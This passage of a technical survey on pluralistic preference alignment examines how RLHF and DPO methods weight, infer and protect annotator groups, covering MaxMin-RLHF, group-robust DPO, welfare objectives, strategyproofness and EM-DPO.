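Shirali and colleagues consider losses that take one label from each group for a pair and depend on the pair only through the policy's and the reference's probabilities. They prove that, with more than three groups, any such loss that leads to π* for every population that follows Bradley-Terry must ignore every pair on which the groups disagree, even if only one group out of five dissents.

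The proof first shows that the loss can depend on the policy only through the score difference m. The expected slope of the loss must then be zero when m equals the average reward difference, whatever the groups' preferences are. The researchers apply this requirement to extreme populations, in which all groups but one are practically certain of their choice and some of the certain groups oppose the others. Only two patterns of labels can then occur, which differ in the uncertain group's label. Their slopes have to cancel, and this ties the slope of each pattern to that of its neighbour. Next, the researchers let two groups be uncertain, with probabilities z and z′ of choosing a. Four patterns are possible, and substituting the relations between neighbours leaves the condition

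slope·(2z − 1)·(2z′ − 1) = 0.

This has to hold for all z and z′, so the slope is zero and the labels with disagreement cannot influence the policy.

The argument needs four groups because at least one certain group must remain on each side after setting aside the two uncertain ones. It does not settle the case of two or three groups, and it does not rule out losses that use something besides the two responses' probabilities, such as the joint model J. Corrected DPO, one such loss, uses every label but only approximates the average reward.

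### Separate reward models

Shirali and colleagues suggest that a less direct method may be more practical. A developer trains one reward model per group on that group's labels, averages the models' outputs by group share, and relabels a dataset of pairs according to the average. DPO then trains on labels that a single reward function could have produced, which is the case it was designed for. The unknown constants in each group's rewards don't matter, because averaging combines them into another constant.

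Each group's reward model can learn from all of that group's labels, and different groups can label different pairs. The relabelling should preserve the size of the difference in average reward, for instance by using σ(r̄(a) − r̄(b)) as a soft label. If the new labels recorded only which response had the higher average, they would again be unanimous, and DPO would push the scores apart without limit.

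The method requires extra training and storage for every group, and the developer must know or estimate who belongs to which group. Strong preferences are also hard to measure. A member of the intense minority picks a over b in about one comparison out of 270. With 100 labels from that group, there is a 69% chance that none favours a, and the best-fitting reward difference is then infinite. The developer must limit the rewards somehow, and with a small sample the limit, more than the data, would determine how much the minority counts. In a language model, labels on similar pairs would reduce this problem.

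### Results on simulated groups

Shirali and colleagues tested the direct methods in an artificial setting small enough to compute π* exactly. It has 40 prompts and 40 responses, arranged on a circle, and three groups of equal size. For every prompt, one group's favourite response is at the prompt's own position, and the other two groups' favourites are 10 places away, one on each side. A group's reward falls linearly with distance from its favourite until it reaches zero. The reference policy is uniform and β = 1.

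The average reward is highest near the two outer positions, but DPO gave most probability to responses around the middle one, roughly in line with the Borda count. Corrected DPO already favoured the outer positions at κ = 1, and did so more strongly at larger κ. The variance correction therefore helped in a case with three distinct groups, which was far from obvious in advance. This is probably because many responses on the circle have little or no reward for anyone. When an outer response beats one of these, the people with strong preferences are on the winning side, so enlarging the difference is correct. The unanimity loss came close to π*, although it trained on less data.

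The researchers then fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, on prompts and responses from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of chatbot conversations. They replaced the human labels with those of three simulated groups, which preferred long, short and medium-length texts respectively. They used 160,800 pairs for training and 17,104 for testing. They trained the baseline on one label per pair, from a randomly chosen group. For the unanimity loss, they repeatedly sampled labels from all three groups until the labels agreed. The table gives the share of test pairs that each trained model ordered the same way as the true average reward, averaged over five runs.

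| | Anonymous labels | Unanimous labels | Gain in individual runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward models | 89.6% | 93.9% | 1.9 to 6.6 points |
| Policies | 67.4% | 71.7% | 1.0 to 8.7 points |

Unanimous labels did better in all ten comparisons, so the direction of the effect is fairly certain, but its size is harder to interpret. A gain of 4.3 points would be about 735 of the 17,104 test pairs, but the paper gives 368. The comparison also favours the unanimity loss, because sampling continued until every training pair had a unanimous label. A developer paying for human labels would have to compare the methods on an equal number of labels, and the baseline might well do better.

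Even with unanimous labels, the policies ordered 28% of the test pairs wrongly, compared with 6% for the reward models, so most of the policies' errors must have a cause other than the mixture of groups. The gap is another reason to train reward models first. The experiment did not include corrected DPO or averaged group models, so how the remedies rank on a real language model is still unknown.

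### Comparing rewards across people

The most serious objection to the average reward is that averaging rewards means treating the consistency of people's choices as the strength of their feelings. Under Bradley-Terry, reward differences measure how consistently people choose one response over another.

Suppose two equally large groups have opposite preferences of equal strength. Members of one group are in a hurry and pick a over b 73% of the time, while members of the other label carefully and pick b 95% of the time. Their reward differences are 1 and −2.94, and the average, −0.97, clearly favours b only because the careful group made fewer mistakes. People who label in a second language, or a group whose members disagree a little among themselves, could lose influence in a similar way.

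The objection disappears if everyone has the same consistency η, as Gölz and colleagues assume, because the average reward is then proportional to average utility. If η varies between groups, the average weights each group by its η as well as its share. People who always make the same choice between two responses have infinite reward differences, so even a tiny group of them would outweigh everyone else.

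The argument for weighted sums also depends on the groups' rewards sharing a scale. Comparisons leave a constant undetermined for each group, but this doesn't affect how a weighted sum ranks responses. If the scale of each group's rewards were arbitrary as well, a developer could reverse the order of any two responses on which the groups disagree by multiplying one group's rewards by a large enough number. Only a rule that follows a single group and ignores the others would avoid this problem.

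Rescaling every group's rewards to the same range, say from 0 to 1, sets a common scale by assumption. With only two responses, this turns the average back into a majority vote. In the population with the intense minority, the average difference would change from −0.78 to +0.40, and the policy would give the majority's answer. With more responses, the normalized average keeps some information about the strength of preferences, but it depends on which responses are in the set, as the Borda count does.

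The Borda count is still not neutral, because it caps each person's influence no matter how much they have at stake. A measure of preference strength that doesn't rely on mistakes would help more. The payments that Whitfill and Slocum collected are one candidate, although wealthier people can offer more for the same improvement.

Halpern et al. (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, train a set of reward functions so that, for each pair of responses, the fraction of functions that score one response higher matches the fraction of annotators who prefer it. They prove that a small set can represent diverse preferences accurately. This method avoids adding up rewards across people and so requires no common scale, but a developer who wants a single policy must still decide how to combine the functions.

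Shirali and colleagues accept part of the objection. They write that in some cases it may be doubtful that a reward function exists, and that the goal should then be stated in terms of choice probabilities. They also warn against treating a trained policy as an expression of what a population collectively wants. They consider how to combine the groups a social and political question, and a policymaker might reasonably give disadvantaged people more weight than their share of the population.

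## Choosing weights for known groups

If each label carries a tag for the annotator's group, such as a country or a profession, the developer can decide how much each group counts. The developer chooses a target share v_g for every group, with the shares adding up to one, and multiplies the loss on each label by

v_g / e_g(a,b),

where e_g(a,b) is the group's effective share, the fraction of the labels on that pair that come from the group. This is importance weighting. In the earlier example, a 30% minority labels a pair half as often as everyone else, so its effective share is about 18%. To restore 30%, the developer multiplies its labels by 1.70 and the majority's by 0.85. Response a then wins 70% of the weighted labels, which matches the population, instead of 82%. The weights on each pair average to one, so the correction changes the mixture of groups but not the pair weight μ(a,b).

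A simpler version uses one weight per group, calculated from the whole dataset. It gives each group the right total weight, but if groups label different pairs, their shares will still be wrong on many of them. Neither version helps if a group never labelled a pair, because there is no label to weight. Weights also affect the result only where the model has to compromise between labels. If a large network can fit every label separately, as it might with one label per pair, reweighting changes how quickly it fits each label but not the result.

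### The price in data

Reweighting makes the fit less precise, because a few labels carry much of the total weight. A standard measure of the loss is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted labels that would give the same precision. If group g supplies a fraction l_g of the labels, and the labels are equally noisy, the effective sample size as a fraction of the real one is

1 / Σ_g (v_g² / l_g).

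For a group that supplies 10% of the labels, the formula gives the following.

| Target share | Weight on the group's labels | Weight on all other labels | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 20% | 2 | 0.89 | 90% |
| 30% | 3 | 0.78 | 69% |
| 50% | 5 | 0.56 | 36% |

Doubling the small group's influence loses little information, but raising it to half of the total loses almost two thirds. With 10,000 labels, the result is then only as precise as 3,600 labels split evenly between the two groups. Discarding majority labels until the groups are equal would be worse, since it leaves only 2,000. Equal influence also gives a careless label from the small group nine times the effect of one from the majority.

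### Two opposed groups

Equal weights don't guarantee that the answers reflect both groups' views. Suppose two groups have opposite rewards and each has half the weight. If d is the first group's reward difference between the two answers in a pair, the pooled preference probability is ½σ(d) + ½σ(−d) = ½ on every pair. The two answers' scores start equal and stay equal, so DPO returns the reference policy. In this case, raising a 10% minority to half the weight replaces the majority's answer with what the model would have said before preference training.

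Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, give an example with three responses. Half of the population assigns rewards of 1, ½ and 0 to A, B and C, and the other half assigns 0, ½ and 1. The three responses tie in the pooled labels. If the developer keeps the group tags and learns the two reward functions separately, a rule that protects the worse-off group can pick B, which gives both groups a reward of ½.

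B is the only such answer if the policy must always give the same response, as Zhong and colleagues assume in this part of their paper. A policy that answers A half the time and C half the time also gives each group ½ on average, and so does a uniform policy. If the reference is uniform, a KL penalty would make the uniform policy the best choice, so training would change nothing, even with the tags.

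### Weights that adapt during training

With fixed weights, the developer has to know in advance which group needs help. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, instead let the weights follow the groups' losses. Their objective is to minimize the DPO loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss. This is equivalent to a game in which the policy minimizes the weighted loss Σ_g v_g·L_g while an opponent sets the shares v_g to maximize it. (Another method with the same abbreviation, GRPO, is Group Relative Policy Optimization. As *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025) explains, it scores several sampled answers to one prompt against their average, so its groups consist of answers.)

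Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw a group with probability N_g/N, its share of the labels, and then draw one of its labels.
2. Compute the DPO loss on that label, and multiply v_g by exp(η·loss·N/N_g), where η is a small step size.
3. Rescale all the v_g so that they sum to one.
4. Update the policy with the gradient of the loss, multiplied by v_g·N/N_g.

The multiplier in the last step is the importance weight from before, target share divided by label share. The factor N/N_g in the second step compensates small groups for being drawn rarely, so each group's weight grows at a rate set by its average loss. For example, with η = 0.01, a group whose loss stays 0.1 above another's gains a factor of e ≈ 2.7 over it in 1,000 steps. (The paper's algorithm omits the minus sign from the DPO loss. Taken literally, it would shift weight towards the groups with the lowest loss.)

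Ramesh and colleagues prove that averaging the policy's parameters over T steps gives a policy whose worst-group loss approaches the lowest achievable value at a rate of 1/√T. Their proof requires the loss to be convex, which it is if the developer trains only the model's last layer.

The method also puts the group's name into the prompt, so the policy can give each group a different answer. Ramesh and colleagues prove that the best policy for the worst-off group then has the same form as in ordinary RLHF, because each group gets its own optimum. The weights matter only because the groups share the network's parameters and have limited data.

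The worst-group loss behaves differently if the deployed model doesn't know the user's group. For a single pair (a, b), the loss of group g at score difference m is −p_g·log σ(m) − (1 − p_g)·log σ(−m), where p_g is the probability that group g prefers a. The losses of two groups differ by (p_1 − p_2)·m, so they are equal only at m = 0. If one group prefers a and the other prefers b, moving m away from zero in either direction raises one group's loss, so the worst-group loss is lowest at m = 0. A 1% minority could therefore keep the policy at the reference.

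If both groups prefer a, the group with less consistent labels has the higher loss and determines how strongly the policy favours a. A group that labels at random would stop all training on the pair. A high loss can therefore mean that the policy serves a group badly or only that the group's labels are noisy. Min-max regret methods remove the effect of noise by subtracting the lowest loss that each group could reach.

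### Results with countries as groups

Ramesh and colleagues tested the adaptive weights on real opinions by fine-tuning Gemma-2B, a small language model, on GlobalOpinionQA, a set of survey questions with the distribution of answers in each country. They used between 309 and 712 questions each for Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. For each question, they took the country's most popular answer as the winner and a random other answer as the loser. Over five runs, the adaptive weights lowered the worst group's loss, raised its accuracy and narrowed the gap between groups compared with ordinary IPO.

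The second and fifth groups gained weight, and these were the two that the model predicted worst before preference training. If the numbers follow the order in which the paper lists the countries, these are Egypt and Japan, with 570 and 712 questions. Neither was short of data, and weighting by group size would have reduced the weight of Japan, the largest group. This is good evidence that size is a poor guide to which group needs help. However, the labels did not represent minorities within each country, so the experiment cannot show whether the method protects them.

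Ramesh and colleagues report that adaptive weights give no significant advantage when groups are equally large and equally hard to learn, and they warn that focusing on the worst group can harm average performance. To limit this harm, they mix the adaptive weights with fixed ones, using (1 − χ)·u_g + χ·v_g, where u_g is the fixed weight and v_g the adaptive one. With five groups, equal fixed weights and χ = ½, no group's weight can fall below 10%. They leave the choice of χ open.

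*TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) restricts the weights more directly, by letting the adaptive weights differ from the training shares by at most a chosen total variation distance. If that distance is 0.2, a group with 10% of the labels can rise to at most 30%. With two groups, the formula above then gives an effective sample size of about 69% or higher. Jian and Yang object that earlier group-robust methods ignore changes within a group, so their loss also guards against new prompts and flipped labels. Their bound on the error in the policy's parameters shrinks only with the fourth root of the smallest group's number of labels, so halving the bound takes sixteen times as many labels from that group.

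### MaxMin-RLHF

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) apply the same priority to rewards instead of losses. They begin with what they call an impossibility result for a single reward model. Suppose that 10% of annotators prefer response *a* in 5% of comparisons, and everyone else prefers it in 75%. The pooled probability is 68%, 63 points from the minority's figure. That distance always equals the difference between the two groups (70 points) times the majority's share of annotators (0.9).

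The proof turns this distance into a loss for the group. Under Bradley-Terry, a gap between choice probabilities requires a gap of at least a proportional size between the rewards. The group's own reward function and the pooled one must therefore differ, and so must the policies that are optimal for them. Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that the group's shortfall is at least a constant times ε·(1 − w_g)/β². Here ε measures how much further the group's preferences are from some other group's than anyone else's are. (Their proof sketch squares the reward gap, so the bound should probably contain the square of ε·(1 − w_g).)

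The result's main point is correct, but it is less specific to single rewards than its name suggests. It measures each group's shortfall against a policy made for that group alone. When groups have conflicting preferences, any single policy falls short of that standard for at least one of them, including the policy that MaxMin-RLHF produces. A developer can choose only which groups fall short and by how much.

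Their method trains one reward model per group. At every step, it finds the group with the lowest value under the current policy and uses PPO to update the policy towards that group's reward. The values of different groups are comparable only if their rewards share a zero point, and Shirali and colleagues showed in their Proposition 3.1 that preference comparisons don't provide one.

In the larger experiment, the researchers used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of annotators with opposed instructions, and they trained Tulu2-7B, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. They first trained single reward models on mixtures of the two groups' preferences.

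| Majority to minority | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority | Average counting groups equally | Average counting people equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% | 68.6% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 60.8% | 64.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 58.8% | 68.5% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 56.8% | 68.9% |

The paper reports the fourth column as the total, and the last column recalculates it with each group weighted by its size. Accuracy for the minority falls below chance once the majority is twice its size. Whether the single reward model gets worse overall depends on whether the average weights groups equally or by size.

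They then compared the trained policies with the original model, using GPT-4 as the judge. The table shows how often the policy's answer won by the minority's standards in three tests, each with a different pair of groups.

| Test | MaxMin-RLHF | One reward model, 1:1 data | One reward model, 10:1 data |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 60.0% | 52.0% | 45.1% |
| P2 | 56.0% | 54.0% | 46.0% |
| P3 | 55.6% | 52.6% | 45.0% |

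MaxMin-RLHF gains a lot over the 10:1 column, but it learned its rewards from 30 training users in each group, so the fair comparison is with the 1:1 column. There it leads by 2 to 8 points, which may be noise, because with only 50 prompts each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points. Balancing the data is probably the first thing to try, since that alone raised the minority's win rate by 7 to 8 points. The majority's win rate in these columns stayed within 2.5 points of its win rate under MaxMin-RLHF.

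### Welfare goals with guarantees

Zhong and colleagues separate learning each group's rewards from deciding how to combine them. If V_g is the average reward that a policy gives to group g (a "party" in their terms), they consider three goals:

- the utilitarian goal maximizes the mean of the V_g;
- the Nash goal maximizes their geometric mean;
- the egalitarian goal maximizes the smallest V_g.

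The geometric mean falls sharply when any V_g approaches zero, so the Nash goal protects badly served groups without ignoring the others.

To learn the rewards, Zhong and colleagues assume that each group's reward is a weighted sum of d known features of the response, and that the groups' weight vectors differ along only r underlying dimensions. Labels from all groups help estimate those dimensions, while each group has its own position along them. The algorithm computes a range of plausible rewards for each group and scores each policy by the lowest welfare those ranges allow. This prevents it from choosing a response whose estimated reward is high only because few labels cover it.

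For all three goals, the welfare lost compared with the best deterministic policy is, up to a constant factor, at most

C·√[(r² + d·r²·log d / M + log(M/δ)) / n]

with probability 1 − δ. Here M is the number of groups, n is the number of labels per group, and C measures how well the labelled pairs cover the best policy's responses. If r is small and there are many groups, this beats learning each group's d weights separately. The choice of goal therefore makes no difference to the guaranteed rate at which the policy improves with data.

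But the best policy under the Nash objective can depend on the constant that Zhong and colleagues add to all rewards to make them positive, as they note. For example, if one response has rewards of 3 and 0 for two groups and another has rewards of 1 and 1, adding 0.5 gives products of 1.75 and 2.25, which favors the second response. Adding 2 gives products of 10 and 9, which favors the first.

In a simulation with 24 groups in three clusters, two pooled reward models, one weighting every label equally and the other weighting every group equally, stayed well short of the best Nash welfare even with 3,000 labels per group. This shows that balanced weights can't replace the lost group tags. It is a weak test of balancing itself, though, because four groups in each cluster supplied twice as many labels as the other four, so each cluster had a third of the weight under either scheme.

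For preferences that no reward function can represent, including cyclic ones, Zhong and colleagues average the groups' preference probabilities with equal weights and look for a maximal lottery. Nash learning on pooled labels also approaches a maximal lottery, but Zhong and colleagues set the group weights explicitly.

### Mixing target distributions

The methods so far combine losses, rewards or preference probabilities. λ-DPO, which Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing*, combines distributions over whole lists of responses. For each prompt it takes several candidates and a target distribution p_k for each quality, such as helpfulness or honesty. It then trains towards the mixture

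p_λ(a) = Σ_k λ_k·p_k(a),

where the weights λ_k sum to one. The loss is the cross-entropy between p_λ and the distribution proportional to exp(s(a)), so with a freely adjustable policy the result is π(a) ∝ π_ref(a)·p_λ(a)^(1/β).

Sun and colleagues do not apply this to groups of people, but the formula allows it. Suppose the rewards in Zhong and colleagues' example are four times as large, so that one group assigns 4, 2 and 0 to A, B and C and the other assigns 0, 2 and 4. Under the Luce choice rule, the first group's distribution is 87%, 12% and 2%. Mixing the two groups' distributions with equal weights, a uniform reference and β = 1 gives a policy that puts 44% on each group's favourite, A and C, and 12% on B. Pooled pairwise labels would give each response a third. At small β, the policy is sensitive to the weights, because the exponent 1/β magnifies any difference between them. With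 weights of 60% for the first group and 40% for the second, and β = 0.1, A gets about 98%.

λ-DPO can draw λ at random for each training example, and Sun and colleagues say that a user can then adjust λ without retraining. But the policy in their formulas doesn't take λ as an input, and the loss is linear in the target, so training with random weights has the same expected effect as training with their average.

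λ-DPO scored 1.0 to 4.8 points higher than ordinary DPO on all four models tested, averaged over six benchmarks. The benchmarks measure knowledge and reasoning, so they are weak evidence of whose preferences the policy follows. Putting all the weight on helpfulness gave an average of 45.63%, and putting it all on honesty gave 45.61%. On these benchmarks, the choice of λ seems to matter much less than the use of full lists.

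### People, groups or the worst-off

No algorithm settles what the target shares should be. One option is equal weight per person, which sets v_g to the group's share of users. The result then doesn't depend on where the developer draws the boundaries between groups, but a minority with stable tastes can lose on every prompt because it is always outnumbered.

Equal weight per group suits cases where the groups are lasting and have their own stake in the outcome, such as countries or professions, and where size shouldn't decide whose perspective counts. But with two groups of 10% and 90%, each member of the smaller group has nine times the influence of each member of the larger one. The weights also depend heavily on how the groups are divided. If the developer splits the 90% group into two, the small group's share of the total weight falls from a half to a third.

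Priority for the worst-off weights groups by how badly the policy serves them, regardless of their size. Chakraborty and colleagues take it from the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, under which society maximizes the lowest utility. A small group gets no extra weight if the policy already serves it well. However, the developer must be able to compare how well groups are doing, and one group that is hard to please can determine the policy for everybody.

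The options can lead to different choices even in a small example. The table gives the rewards of a 90% majority and a 10% minority for three responses, with the best value of each goal in bold.

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority's reward | 1.0 | 0.55 | 0.4 |
| Minority's reward | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Mean per person | **0.91** | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Mean per group | 0.55 | 0.53 | **0.65** |
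| Geometric mean of the groups | 0.32 | 0.52 | **0.60** |
| Lowest reward | 0.1 | **0.5** | 0.4 |

The last row depends on the groups' zero points. Adding 1 to all of the minority's rewards would make response a the best in that row. A policy that randomizes between responses can do better for the worst-off group than any single response. Answering with a 36% of the time and c 64% of the time gives each group an average reward of 0.61.

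Equal weight per person seems the most defensible default, because it doesn't require dividing people into groups or setting a common zero for the groups' rewards. A developer who uses other weights should say which group gains and why.

### Annotators who misreport

Weights also give annotators a reason to lie. If a label from a small group counts nine times as much, people in the majority gain by claiming to belong to it. Even if everyone reports their group truthfully, people can exaggerate their preferences. A method is strategyproof if honest labelling is always a person's best choice. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) prove that neither MaxMin-RLHF nor the utilitarian form of Zhong and colleagues' method is strategyproof.

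Their example has two annotators and two responses, a and b, with features (½, ½) and (¾, 0). The first annotator cares only about the first feature and the second only about the second, so their rewards are ½ and ½ for a, and ¾ and 0 for b. With honest labels, the policy that maximizes total reward chooses a. If the first annotator instead labels as though they disliked the second feature as much as they like the first, the estimated totals become ½ for a and ¾ for b, and the policy chooses b. The first annotator's true reward then rises from ½ to ¾, and the second's falls from ½ to 0.

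Kleine Buening and colleagues construct a case in which one dishonest annotator among k makes the policy almost as bad as possible, however large k is. This annotator disagrees with all the others and exaggerates a preference about a feature that matters to nobody. This worst case relies on averaging rewards, which, unlike the Borda count, doesn't cap one person's influence.

Preventing manipulation entirely can greatly reduce welfare. By the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, a strategyproof voting rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose from a fixed pair of options, and Kleine Buening and colleagues show that the same applies to RLHF. With k annotators, a policy that follows one of them achieves about 1/k of the best possible average welfare if the others get nothing from that person's favourite response. A fixed pair of responses may be worthless to everyone. In the worst case, any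 strategyproof method therefore achieves at most 1/k of the best possible welfare, no matter how many labels the annotators supply.

They avoid this limit by adding an assumption and accepting a weaker guarantee. Their method estimates each annotator's feature weights, takes the median of each weight across annotators, and uses the medians to choose a policy cautiously. One person's exaggeration hardly moves a median. An annotator's possible gain from lying shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of labels per person. The method assumes that the policy can vary each feature independently of the others. The example with two responses violates this assumption, because the policy there can gain more of one feature only by giving up some of the other.

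With k annotators who each provide n labels, the welfare loss has one term that shrinks as k grows and another that grows as k/√n. If the number of annotators doubles, each must provide four times as many labels to keep the second term constant. Using the median weight prevents one person from dominating, as they could with an average, but it can also exclude minorities. If 70% of annotators share one weight for a feature and 30% share the opposite weight, the median is the majority's weight, and the 30% have no influence on that feature.

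## Estimating the weights of hidden groups

Importance weights, adaptive weights and separate reward models all require a group tag for each annotator. Many datasets have no tags, or have tags such as age and country that don't match the differences in taste. If the dataset records which labels came from the same annotator, a developer can try to infer the groups from the labels and estimate each group's share at the same time.

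### Expectation-maximization with DPO

The usual tool is expectation-maximization (EM), a method for fitting models with unobserved variables. It alternates between estimating those variables from the current model and refitting the model to the estimates. EM-DPO, by Chidambaram and colleagues, applies EM to preference labels, treating each annotator's group as the unobserved variable.

The developer chooses the number of groups, K, and keeps a policy and an estimated share of the annotators, w_g, for each group g. The policy for group g has scores s_g, so it predicts that a member of the group prefers a to b with probability σ(s_g(a) − s_g(b)). Let L_g(i) be the predicted probability that a member of group g would make all the choices annotator i made, which is the product of the predicted probabilities of those choices. Each round has three steps.

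1. Compute the responsibility of each group for each annotator, which is the estimated probability that annotator i belongs to group g: γ_g(i) = w_g·L_g(i) / Σ_h w_h·L_h(i).
2. Set each share w_g to the average of γ_g(i) over all annotators.
3. Train each group's policy with DPO on all the labels, multiplying the loss on annotator i's labels by γ_g(i).

The first step applies Bayes' rule, with the current shares as the prior. The second step finds the shares that maximize the expected log-likelihood, subject to their summing to one. Each annotator counts once in the shares, however many labels they gave, but annotators with more labels have more influence on the third step.

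The first formula assumes that annotators from every group see the same kinds of prompt. If nurses mostly labelled medical prompts, the prompts themselves would be evidence of who belongs to that group, and the formula would ignore it. (The algorithm in the paper's main text also omits β from the predictions, but the derivation in its appendix includes it. At β = 0.1, omitting it would make every score difference ten times too large and the responsibilities far too confident.)

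### One round by hand

Suppose there are two groups with current shares of 0.7 and 0.3, and an annotator labels three pairs. The table shows the probability of the annotator's choices under each group's policy.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First label | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Second label | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Third label | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Product, L_g | 0.072 | 0.280 |
| Product times share | 0.0504 | 0.0840 |
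| Responsibility, γ_g | 0.375 | 0.625 |

The last row divides each entry above it by their sum, 0.1344. Before any labels, the model's probability that the annotator belongs to group 2 is 0.3. The first label raises this to 0.46, and all three raise it to 0.625. Nine labels with the same pattern would raise it to 0.96.

Suppose there are nine other annotators, whose responsibilities for group 2 add up to 2.5. The updated share of group 2 is then (2.5 + 0.625)/10 = 0.3125, and that of group 1 is 0.6875.

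In the DPO step, the annotator's labels are weighted by responsibility, 0.375 for group 1's policy and 0.625 for group 2's. Each label raises the winner's score relative to the loser's by the responsibility times one minus the predicted probability. The first label therefore pushes group 1's policy by 0.375 × 0.6 = 0.225 and group 2's by 0.625 × 0.2 = 0.125. Group 1's policy moves more, although the annotator is less likely to belong to group 1, because that policy gave the label a lower probability. The two policies stay different only because other annotators, whose responsibilities are higher for group 1, push its policy back.

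A simpler variant assigns each annotator entirely to the best-fitting group, as MaxMin-RLHF does to form its reward clusters. The annotator above would then count fully toward group 2, although the evidence favors that group by only 5 to 3. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) uses this variant to estimate the average reward. It fits a reward function to each cluster and averages these functions, weighting each by its number of users. An error in the cluster sizes therefore carries over into the average.

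### Merging the policies by regret

EM-DPO produces K policies, but a developer who doesn't know which group a user belongs to may need a single one. Chidambaram and colleagues merge them by limiting each group's regret, which is the reward that the group loses under the merged policy π compared with its own policy π_g:

R_g(π) = E_{π_g}[r_g(a)] − E_π[r_g(a)].

The merged policy minimizes the largest regret, with negative regrets set to zero, plus the usual KL penalty. The score s_g can replace r_g, so no separate reward model is necessary. The two differ by a constant for each prompt, which cancels in the subtraction. The groups' rewards therefore don't need a common zero point, as they do in MaxMin-RLHF, but they still need a common scale.

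For example, suppose two groups have deterministic policies. Group 1 answers a, which it prefers by a reward difference of 2, and group 2 answers b, which it prefers by 1. If the merged policy answers a with probability x, the regrets are 2(1 − x) and x. Ignoring the KL penalty, the larger regret is smallest when the two are equal, at x = ⅔. The groups' shares don't enter this calculation, so x would be ⅔ whether group 1 were 1% or 99% of the population. The estimated shares matter only because they help determine who belongs to which group.

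One version of the merging step searches only among mixtures of the K policies. This reduces the problem to a small two-player game between the mixture weights and the group weights, with no further training. The version used in the experiments trains a new policy on the original labels. It weights each annotator's labels by Σ_g v_g·γ_g(i), runs some batches of DPO, measures the regrets, then raises the weights v_g of the groups with high regret by a factor of exp(η·R_g).

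The weights v_g start out equal, so every annotator has the same weight and the first batches are ordinary DPO. The weights don't move far later either. With the paper's settings, η = 0.01 and 20 rounds, a group whose regret stays 3 above the others' gains a factor of about 1.8 in weight relative to them. If it makes up 30% of annotators, its effective share rises to about 44%. This assumes that the factors accumulate from round to round, as in the multiplicative-weights method named in the paper. The update as printed uses only the current regrets, which would keep the weights within a few percent of equal.

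### When hidden groups can be recovered

EM always returns K groups, whether or not the data contain any information about them. Chidambaram and colleagues study when the data do, under the assumption that a person's reward is a weighted sum of known features of the response. Write t for a person's list of feature weights, their taste. (The paper's letter for it is β.)

Suppose half the population has taste t and the other half has taste −t, and each person labels one pair. The pooled labels then split evenly on every pair, whatever t is, just as they would if everyone were indifferent. Adding more people would therefore never reveal the two groups.

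Asking each person to choose the best of three responses can reveal hidden groups that pairwise comparisons miss. Suppose half the population assigns rewards of 2, 0 and −2 to responses a, b and c, and the other half assigns −2, 0 and 2. Every pairwise comparison then splits evenly, as it would if everyone were indifferent. Under the Luce choice rule, however, people choosing among all three pick a 44% of the time, b 12% and c 44%, whereas an indifferent population would pick each a third of the time. The gap between b's share and a third also indicates how strong the tastes are. With rewards of 1, 0 and −1 for one half and the reverse for the other, b would get 24%.

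The general result comes from econometrics, where Fox and colleagues proved it in 2012. With infinitely many people, each making one choice, the whole distribution of tastes is identifiable under four conditions:

- each choice has at least three options;
- the features of the options vary over an open region that includes zero, so they can change independently and by small amounts;
- people's tastes are independent of the options they see;
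- the moments of the taste distribution do not grow too fast, which holds for normal, uniform and exponential distributions.

The second condition is the hardest to meet with text, because two responses can't differ by an arbitrarily small amount and nobody has a complete list of the features that matter. The theorem also doesn't establish how many people a developer would need.

The negative result for pairs relies on a special case, perfectly opposed groups of equal size. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models*, prove that anonymous comparisons determine the rewards and shares of two Bradley-Terry groups if every pair among at least five responses has enough labels. The exceptions form a set of measure zero, so randomly drawn rewards and shares would almost never be among them. Five responses give ten pairwise probabilities for nine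 unknowns (four free rewards per group and one share), while four responses give only six probabilities for seven unknowns, too few to determine them.

This result has limited practical use for language models, since a typical dataset has one pair per prompt rather than ten. Zhang and colleagues also don't consider how many labels the estimate would need, and groups close to an exceptional case would presumably need a great many. For complete rankings, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* cites a similar result, also with exceptions, that covers up to two groups when there are six responses and up to six groups when there are eight.

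The other remedy is to collect several labels from each person. Chidambaram and colleagues note that if a person's pairs vary along every feature, the log-odds of their choices determine t exactly. Doing this requires at least as many different pairs as there are features, and the person's choice probability on each pair, which a single label doesn't give. They conclude that the method is impractical for realistic reward models.

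But finding a few groups takes much less data than measuring every person's taste. Suppose again that the two halves of the population have tastes t and −t, with a reward difference of 1 on each pair. If each person labels two pairs, both choices match the same group's taste 61% of the time, compared with 50% in an indifferent population. Shirali and colleagues use the same kind of signal in the variance correction they derive from linked labels. Once the two groups' tastes are known, five labels per person are enough to assign 88% of people to the right group.

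### Simulated personalities

Chidambaram and colleagues tested EM-DPO on Mistral 7B, an open language model, with five rounds of EM. The first test used MPI, a set of 990 phrases such as "act wild and crazy", each scored on one of five personality traits. They simulated users with three personalities. The first two had exactly opposite tastes and made up 30% of users each, and the third made up 40%. Each simulated user made one choice from either two or three phrases.

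For each personality, the table gives the accuracy of whichever policy suits it best. The last column weights the personalities by their shares.

| | First (30%) | Second, its opposite (30%) | Third (40%) | All users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% | 58.0% |
| EM-DPO, two phrases | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% | 58.0% |
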